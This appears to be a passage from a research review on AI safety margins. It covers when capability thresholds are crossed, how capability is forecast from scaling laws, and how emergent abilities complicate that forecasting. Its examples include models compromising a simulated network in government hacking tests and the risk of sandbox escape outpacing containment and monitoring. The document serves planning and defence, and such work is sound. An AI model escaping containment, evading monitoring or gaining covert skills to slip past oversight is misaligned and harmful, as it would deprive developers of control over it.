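If they are right, the most important protection at present is models' apparent lack of covert skills, which weakens as models become more capable. Monitoring would have to take over before models acquire those skills, and METR's doubts about the monitoring make it hard to say whether it could. A developer in this position shouldn't count the inability argument and the monitoring as two full layers of protection. It needs to test up to what capability level the monitoring works alone, because the inability argument will eventually stop holding.

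### Why the capability threshold belongs below the tested limit

Setting the capability threshold exactly at the safeguard's tested limit would leave the developer no time to respond. A small error in the capability test could also let a model pass the limit while it appeared to be below the threshold. The threshold should be far enough below the limit to cover both that error and the capability the model may gain while the developer installs a stronger safeguard.

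The right distance between the threshold in a policy and a safeguard's limit depends on the safeguard. It should be wide for defenses against theft, because their limit can fall while the threshold stays the same. For monitoring, a developer could define the threshold as the maximum amount by which a model's capability may exceed its monitor's. The threshold would then rise automatically with each better monitor.

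Safety margins are hard to quantify. In 2024 Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer, saying that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

### Why thresholds written in advance are hard to measure

Anthropic has had difficulty defining its capability threshold for automated research. The company added the threshold in 2024 for AI systems that could significantly advance AI development. In 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically speeding up progress. It rewrote the definition in the 2026 policy, then revised it in April and July. In the July changelog, the company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

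Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also count a doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or $9 \times 9 = 81$-fold. Anthropic has to compare the observed rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and nobody can observe that second rate. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research a great deal but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady.

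It soon proved hard to tell whether research had accelerated by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in its public August report that the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. No existing measure of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

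METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR had extensive access to private data for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion. Simpler tests are less useful than they were, because Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

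Loose wording also causes problems. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework that reasonable observers could interpret differently. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the skills that make up a dangerous ability. A developer could test for these earlier, while its models still fail at some of them and those failures still help locate the limit. But a model might become dangerous in a way the list doesn't cover.

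In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Since then it has had to argue that each model is far enough from the threshold. This approach lets a developer update its tests as models change, but the developer chooses them after it has built the model it wants to release.

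## Forecasting capability before the training run

Besides the tested limit, a developer needs a forecast of the new model's capability. In most methods, the developer trains a series of small models, measures their capability, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates it to the planned run. Underestimating capability is dangerous, whereas overestimating it wastes money on safeguards.

### Predicting loss from compute

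When a developer trains larger and larger models by the same method, their loss falls along a smooth curve. The usual formula is a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

$C$ is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, and the developer fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to its small models. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The floor $c$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. $L - c$ plotted against $C$ on logarithmic scales is a straight line, so a few small runs can be enough to fit it.

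Suppose $c$ is 1.7, $b$ is −0.05 and the current model has a loss of 2.5 (all invented numbers). The part above the floor is 0.8. Ten times the compute multiplies that part by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, so it falls to 0.71 and the loss falls to 2.41.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted this formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. Some teams now publish their forecasts before the run, so that nobody can choose the formula with hindsight. *About Delphi*, by Marin, a team that develops AI models in the open, describes a forecast for a run of $10^{23}$ operations. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. On the invented curve above, a 0.2% error in the loss is equivalent to an error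 of about 15% in compute, or 0.06 orders of magnitude, which is much smaller than a margin of half an order of magnitude.

Another Marin forecast underestimated the model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word fragment, and that the finished model achieved a lower loss. A developer relying on this forecast for a safety margin would have had slightly less margin than it thought.

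Academic tests often cover much shorter distances. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a "far extrapolation" benchmark in which researchers fit a formula to 400 runs and predict the loss of seven larger ones, 1.7 to 5.4 times beyond them in compute. Even over that distance, two newer formulas did substantially better than the standard one. Marin's much longer forecast may have worked so well because the team scaled up all its models using a single recipe.

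A tenfold jump to a new frontier model is well within the range over which OpenAI and Marin extrapolated loss, provided the developer doesn't change its methods much. But even an accurate loss forecast doesn't cover dangerous skills or the effects of reinforcement learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, notes that overall loss is predictable before training but that individual capabilities can change too abruptly to extrapolate this way.

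### Predicting task scores from loss

A developer can add a second step that converts the predicted loss into a score on a practical task or benchmark. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried this on two language models with about 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

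Their first step predicts a task loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the correct answers to the task's questions. The formula separates the number of parameters, $N$, from the amount of training data, $D$:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second step turns the task loss into an accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

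The constant $b$ is roughly the score a model would get by guessing, $a + b$ is the ceiling, and $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them. The constant $k$ is negative, so accuracy rises as loss falls.

For four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the forecasts for both models came within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The forecasts were least accurate on two sets of science questions, where they were too low, by about 17% on the harder set.

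By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, the two large models used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model on the ladder. But Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks with noisier results, and every question was multiple choice, with the model's answer taken to be the option it assigned the highest probability. Escaping from a sandbox involves no such list of options. Marin applies a similar two-step forecast to benchmarks on which models write their own answers, including HumanEval (short programs) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

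The S-curve can magnify a small error in the predicted loss. For a task with a guessing score of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and a $k$ of −10, an error of 0.02 in the loss moves the forecast by nearly 4 points in the middle of the curve, but by less than a third of a point near the top. The middle is also where a model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, which is the change a developer most needs to predict.

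### Predicting task scores directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and fit the score to compute in one step:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is the share of tasks the model gets right, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If a model solves 20% of the tasks, $-\ln Q$ is 1.61. With an $\alpha$ of 0.3, ten times the compute halves this to 0.81, which corresponds to a score of 45%. Another tenfold increase would bring the score to 67%.

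Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the formula to scores on twelve benchmarks and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. The average error was about 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. The two-step method's errors on the same data were about three times as large. They attribute this to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

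Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step. The results probably don't conflict, because Bhagia and colleagues were extrapolating much further, to models trained on far more data per parameter than any on the ladder. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points better than guessing. The direct method therefore looks suitable for a developer whose current model is already fairly good at a task and whose next run is somewhat larger. It was tested over a 6.7-fold jump, a little short of tenfold.

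In 2023 OpenAI used a similar formula to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left the hardest problems out of the forecast, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that some capabilities remain hard to predict. The excluded problems matter most for a safety margin, since dangerous tasks tend to be among those that small models can't do.

A backtest gives some idea of how far ahead the direct method can forecast when models write their own answers. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) predicted how well the largest of eight open models in one family would solve mathematics problems, using the models trained with less compute. On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only once they included models within about two orders of magnitude of the largest model's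 compute. Even then, the error in $-\ln Q$, where $Q$ is the success rate, was around 10%. For a model that solves 20% of the problems, the forecast could be anywhere from about 17% to 23%.

That is accurate enough to be useful for a tenfold jump, but the forecast depends on the training data staying the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a general web dataset, the models scored no better than chance on code and mathematics, however much compute was used. A developer that adds many hacking exercises to its training data therefore can't rely on a curve fitted to its earlier models' hacking scores. The formula also covers only pretraining, and Krajewski and colleagues did not calculate a range likely to contain the true score for each forecast.

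### Predicting the rest of a run from its early stages

Once a run has started, the developer can extrapolate from the run itself instead of from smaller models. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), developers can generally estimate a model's final loss once training is about a third complete.

Task scores are harder to forecast because they follow many different curves. Some rise steadily, others level off and a few get worse. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small neural network to continue the curves instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20% of training, and the probabilities the model being trained gives to individual words in a test text, to predict the remaining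 scores.

Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the standard S-shaped formula, even though Hu and colleagues gave the formula an advantage by supplying it with the true loss at each later point. The network also gives a range with each forecast. These ranges should have contained 80% of the true scores and contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture.

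These are good results, but the method is of limited use before a run. A developer needs containment in place before it has scores from the first 20% of training, although it could still stop then. The forecast from 20% to the end also covers only a fivefold increase in compute, and all the tasks were multiple choice.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use a signal that takes less compute. They give the model a solution written by an expert (in their tests, a stronger AI model) and measure how well the model predicts each next step, for example how often the expert's next word fragment is among its top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones, so this measure can improve while the model's score is still near zero.

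In one test, Patel and colleagues used the early stages of a 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy after 18 times as much compute. Their measure had a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute, but it gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. All ten were fairly simple multiple-choice tests, and the data came from a single run. To make a forecast before training, a developer would need to fit the measure to small models and extend it to a large one, and it is not yet known whether that would work.

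### Forecasting a high quantile instead of an average

Most of these forecasts estimate the middle of the likely range, so a new model will exceed them about half the time. A safety margin needs a level that the model probably won't exceed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a level, called a capability boundary. For a given amount of pretraining compute, it is the score that 98% of models stay at or below (the 0.98 quantile).

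The boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, $z = \log_{10} C$:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{H}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}$$

It rises from a floor of $y_0$ to a ceiling of $y_0 + H$. An ordinary fit would put the curve through the middle of the data, because it penalizes a miss equally in both directions. Zhang and colleagues instead use the quantile loss, also called pinball loss. If a model's true score is $y$, the penalty is

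$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0.98\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ 0.02\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total penalty, while a model 10 points below it adds only 0.2. Imagine 100 models with the same compute, of which 5 lie above the curve. Raising the curve by one point saves $5 \times 0.98 = 4.9$ on those models and costs $95 \times 0.02 = 1.9$ on the rest, so the fitting procedure raises it. When only 2 models remain above, the saving and the cost are both 1.96, and the curve stops there with 98% of the models below it. (Zhang and colleagues smooth the corner in this penalty slightly to make the calculation easier.)

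The data come from about 5,000 models on public leaderboards and more than 2,000 that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves. Nearly all had been post-trained, and many are variants that different people made from the same base model. The boundary therefore includes much of the improvement people have achieved after pretraining, which most of the other methods leave out. The horizontal axis, however, still shows only pretraining compute.

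A single odd model could determine the curve if a developer fitted it to the highest score instead of the 0.98 quantile, even though using the highest score might seem safer. One variant of a 1-billion-parameter model scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best variant of the same base model scored 36%. The higher-scoring variant has "Benchmaxx" in its name, which suggests that somebody trained it to do well on benchmarks. A developer setting a safety margin should still investigate such a model before ignoring it, in case the improvement is real.

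The table gives the boundary at $10^{24}$ operations and shows whether a curve fitted to older models gave nearly the right coverage for newer ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Boundary at $10^{24}$ operations | Coverage within about 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Not always |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% | Yes |
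| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Yes |

On GPQA, about 2 in 100 models pretrained with $10^{24}$ operations should score above 42.4%. This figure isn't an upper limit, because it describes released models, and a new training method could push scores past it.

A leading developer should expect to exceed the boundary more than 2% of the time, because it has better data and training methods than most of the developers on the leaderboard. The leaderboard is full of variants of small open models, such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, often made by people with modest resources. A leading developer would do better to fit the curve to its own models and those of its closest competitors, although it would then have far fewer points. With 50 models, the top 2% is a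 single model, so the developer would probably have to use a lower quantile, such as 0.9, and allow separately for results above it.

### Testing the boundary on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models by date into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to each of the first three periods and checked it against the next. Their main measure was coverage, the share of newer models that scored at or below the earlier period's boundary, which would ideally be 98%. Coverage was within about 2 percentage points of that on four of the six benchmarks.

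An error of 2 points matters because it is as large as the probability a developer cares about. If the coverage is 96% instead of 98%, twice as many models exceed the boundary as the developer planned for. Good coverage is also fairly easy to achieve, because most models score far below the best. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's coverage was off by 2.2 points, while that of a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. The results are good evidence that the boundary changes slowly on these four benchmarks, but they don't show that the chance of exceeding it is 2% rather than 4%.

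The boundary kept rising in mathematics, where more than the expected 2% of newer models exceeded the old curve. The same happened to a lesser extent with instruction following. When Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026, the old boundary still held on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. The mathematics boundary had risen mostly among the models with the most compute, which most resemble a new frontier model.

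In a separate fit for models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the increase probably came from training models of the same size on more data, so the boundary at fixed compute would have moved less.

Post-training raises scores most on the benchmarks whose boundaries move. Base models score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Zhang and colleagues did not test hacking, but it probably has more in common with mathematics than with MMLU-Pro, because developers can improve it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A developer should therefore expect the boundary for hacking to move. It could refit the curve every few months and add an allowance for any further rise before the new model is finished.

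These tests never extrapolated in compute, which is the method's biggest weakness for forecasting a larger run. Zhang and colleagues compared older and newer models only where their compute overlapped, so they showed that the boundary can hold for a few months, not that it can predict the result of a tenfold increase in compute. An S-curve is risky to extend because its ceiling is hard to estimate until some models get close to it. Compute can also be a poor predictor of scores among the strongest models. In data on frontier models, GPQA scores rose with compute, but MATH Level 5 scores did not.

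A developer could use the direct formula to extend the trend to the planned compute, and the quantile fit to estimate how far above the trend a model might land. This assumes that scores will be spread as widely among larger models as among existing ones, which may be wrong. Testing hundreds of models on a realistic hacking benchmark would be expensive, but a smaller set may be enough. Zhang and colleagues chose models that cover the range of compute well and recovered nearly the same boundary at about 20% of the full testing cost, and at as little as 5% on two of the benchmarks.

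### Dangerous skills that small models lack

All these methods need small models to show some sign of the skill. On a benchmark of realistic break-ins, small models may solve nothing, which leaves forecasters with no trend to extend.

One remedy is to give each model many attempts. If a model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding at each attempt, it will most likely fail all of 100 tasks when given one attempt at each. With 1,000 attempts per task, it should solve about 63 of them at least once, because $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted their formulas for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Repeated attempts made the curve simpler, but at 10,000 attempts the forecasts required models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude of the target instead of 2.

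Expert solutions may also give early signs of a capability. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to correct written solutions, and found that the relationship between this probability and the success rate was already stable in models five orders of magnitude smaller than the target. The resulting forecasts were no more accurate overall than those based on compute. A developer could ask its security team to write out a successful escape from a sandbox, then track how well each new model predicts the steps. It would have to keep the document out of the training data and away from anyone who might use it. The measure would miss a model that finds a route the team didn't think of, and Patel and colleagues have not tested their version on agents.

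Neither remedy helps much if a skill appears suddenly between one model and the next. For this case, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a formula that uses only small models to predict whether an ability will appear in a larger one. It works for models with up to four times as much compute, but the developer is planning a tenfold jump.

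## Allowing for abilities that appear suddenly

A forecast from small models fails if the large model develops a skill that none of them has. Researchers call such a skill an emergent ability. They have argued since 2022 over whether these abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how tests are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview published in October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested. The answer affects the safety margin because a sudden jump could take a model past the tested limit of its safeguards even if every earlier model had looked harmless.

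### Skills that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples. As training compute increases, scores stay near the level of guessing for a long stretch and then rise steeply.

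The GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. For Google's LaMDA models, the threshold was about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, models trained with roughly $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

Word in Context, a test of understanding what a word means in a given sentence, is the most worrying example for someone planning to increase training compute tenfold. GPT-3, trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, failed the test, and its developers plausibly suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google later trained its PaLM models with the same kind of design, and the score jumped between a model trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and one trained with ten times as many, which showed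 that more compute was enough.

These amounts of compute can change. Wei and colleagues note that better training data might bring an ability out in a smaller model. Some techniques for improving a model's performance also work only in larger models. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step began to help only at around $10^{23}$ operations, so a technique that adds nothing when testers try it on a small model may still help a large one.

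### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task needs $n$ correct steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

$$P = p^n$$

For a task of 30 steps, a per-step accuracy of 0.90 gives a success rate of about 4%. An accuracy of 0.95 gives 21%, and 0.99 gives 74%.

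The table applies this to a series of models, on the assumption that ten times the compute halves $-\ln P$, as in the earlier example of forecasting scores directly from compute. Since $-\ln P = n(-\ln p)$, ten times the compute also halves $-\ln p$ for each step.

| Compute relative to the present model | Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps out of 30 | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
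| 1/100 | 66% | 10.3 | 0.0003% |
| 1/10 | 81% | 5.7 | 0.18% |
| 1 | 90% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.8 | 45% |

Every model in the table lies on one smooth curve. But someone who tested each model on 100 tasks would probably see no successes from the two smallest and about 4, 21 and 45 from the next three, and might well conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only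 for choosing the correct option and another that requires an exact match with the correct answer. They also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition models by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

The public version of this argument went further than the paper. An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable emergent capabilities. The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly allows that large models may have real ones.

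The steps of a real task are also not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and this can make the rise even steeper. Suppose a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.90 learns to notice its mistakes and retries each failed step once, with the same chance of success. It now fails a step only if both attempts fail, so its per-step accuracy rises to $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and its success rate on the whole task rises from 4% to 74%. A developer that measured only first attempts would see no change.

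### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues couldn't use it to predict how large a model had to be before its score rose. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where there is no chain of steps to get right.

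The evidence from multiple-choice tests conflicts. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) still found jumps on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval, both with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. The two groups studied different models and tests, so both could be right, but a developer can't count on a smoother score to remove every jump.

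Du and colleagues found that the improvement began once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size. This could help a developer, because loss is the quantity it can forecast best. If a skill appeared in an earlier model at a loss of 2.2, the developer can estimate whether the next model will get below 2.2. But nobody knows where that level is until someone has trained a model past it, so the method gives no warning of a dangerous skill that no model has yet shown.

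There is also some evidence of abrupt change inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped at the same time in a small model, and interprets this as a real reorganization. But a small model's vocabulary is very different from hacking ability, so the finding mainly shows that sudden changes are possible.

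Caballero and colleagues explain emergence with a broken power law, a curve that follows one exponent up to some amount of compute and another exponent beyond it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may really appear this way. Such a break can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 4% of the time, and all the data so far fit the direct formula with an exponent of 0.1. Ten times the compute should raise the success rate to 8%. If the exponent changes to 0.6 just beyond the present model, the rate will be about 45%, which would have taken a million times the compute on the old curve. The break could be impossible to detect from earlier models, even if the curve fits all of them perfectly.

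Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to predict such jumps by fine-tuning smaller models on the task, which makes the ability appear in a smaller model than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of fine-tuning, they could estimate when the ability would appear without it, in some cases as far ahead as the fourfold increase in compute mentioned earlier. A developer using this method for a dangerous skill would have to train a model in that skill, and so would need containment good enough for the fine-tuned model as well.

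### How often task scores follow a trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined an earlier project's results on 46 tasks, including several widely used benchmarks. They checked whether each task's scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved this predictably. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, got worse as models improved, changed direction, or jumped.

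The 61% figure is evidence that a developer has to check each task for a trend before relying on one. It isn't the chance of a dangerous surprise, because it includes scores that get worse with scale, which don't threaten a safeguard. It also includes S-shaped rises, which Lourie and colleagues count as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, although Bhagia and colleagues forecast several tasks well with S-curves.

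A trend found in one project may also be missing in another. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores changed direction in one project but followed a clean trend in a second. The two projects differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models showed no trend because they covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues used data from only these two projects, and they think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties.

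One such technique is more careful tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no scaling law for the loss, but with 256 they got an accurate one. Some apparent irregularity may therefore come from badly tuned small models.

The same work relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if their size and architecture differ. Lourie and colleagues did not retest this finding, which they present as a way around unpredictable task scores. The requirement for the same data is a serious limitation for frontier developers, who usually change their data between generations. If the new mix contains more code, a hacking skill that appeared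 at a loss of 2.2 last time might appear at 2.3, earlier in the run than the developer planned for. Losses are also difficult to compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

### Which score matters for a safeguard

Containment fails when a model completes a whole escape. A model that gets 29 steps right and one wrong may still be inside, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of the danger. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is about whether a model has actually mastered a task, as well as about the mathematical form of the score. Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about every published example, a rise from 4% to 74% on the whole task is a real change for anyone relying on the sandbox.

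A smoother score can still give warning of that change. In the table, the smallest model already gets 66% of steps right, but a tester would need about 300,000 attempts to expect a single success on the whole task. However, the developer has to find the smoother score before the ability appears. Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after other researchers had published the jumps, which is much easier than doing so for a skill that no model has yet shown.

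Small errors in forecasting per-step accuracy also become large errors in forecasting success on the whole task. If a developer forecasts a per-step accuracy of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.97, its success rate on a 30-step task will be 40% instead of 21%. If the model can try many times, it becomes dangerous long before its success rate per attempt starts to rise steeply.

### A jump on the UK's hardest hacking test

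In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that looks like a jump in ability. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to compromise without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

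AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions. The network had automated defenses and no planted way in, but no security team was watching it, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a higher token limit, or different prompting. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company, but it does show a large difference between two generations of models.

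These results don't show whether the improvement was sudden. Eleven successes in 11 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 attempts and all of them failed, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. On a task of 30 independent steps, going from 22% to 76% would take a rise in per-step accuracy from about 95% to 99%. That is a big improvement, but it could have been gradual.

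The change was less dramatic on tests with less extreme results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on the company's own hacking tests. The average success rate on one set rose from 27% to 59%. On another set, it rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, 15% to 30% on the medium ones and 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. These tests differ from AISI's, so the comparison is loose. But GPT-5.6 Sol could clearly do some of this work, and a developer looking only at its results on Zero Energy would have missed that.

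An earlier AISI test, The Last Ones, gives a better example of partial scoring. It simulates a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next-best model, had averaged 16. No model had finished the attack before Mythos Preview, so the completion rate had stayed at zero even though Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average.

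Good results on one test don't reliably predict results on a harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison reported by The Decoder, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

AISI also tracks a smoother measure, models' time horizons on hacking tasks, though it calls this kind of benchmark an inexact predictor of performance. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May that newer models had exceeded that trend too. Over a year, horizons grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The measure did give warning, but a developer that had used the November trend without a margin would have underestimated the time horizons of the next year's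 models by at least half.

### Widening the margin for a possible break

Before a training run, a developer can divide a dangerous task into steps and test each one separately, starting the model with the earlier steps already complete. It should keep the scores separate, because an average can hide a single step that blocks the whole task. Suppose a model gets 29 steps right 99% of the time and one step right only 5% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 96%, which would suggest a 28% chance of completing the task, but the actual chance is less than 4%. If the next model learns the missing step as well as the others, the chance rises to 74%.

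This kind of jump fits a suggestion by Michaud and colleagues that models learn many small, separate skills and that larger models learn more of them. A task that needs several skills would become possible when the model learned the last one.

Testing steps one at a time misses some of what a long task requires, such as keeping track of a plan and recovering from mistakes, so the developer should also run the whole task and record how far the model gets. Progress is harder to measure on a network like Zero Energy, which has no intended route, but testers can define milestones that any successful attempt would have to reach. They can check whether older models' partial scores would have predicted the present model's success on the whole task. If not, the developer has little reason to rely on partial scores to predict the next model's success.

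To set the margin, the developer can calculate the success rate on the whole task assuming the new model will learn its weakest step. In the example, the developer would plan for 74% instead of a forecast based on the present 4%. If the containment is adequate only against a model that nearly always fails, the developer has no margin for a sudden jump in success, even if average accuracy has followed a smooth trend.

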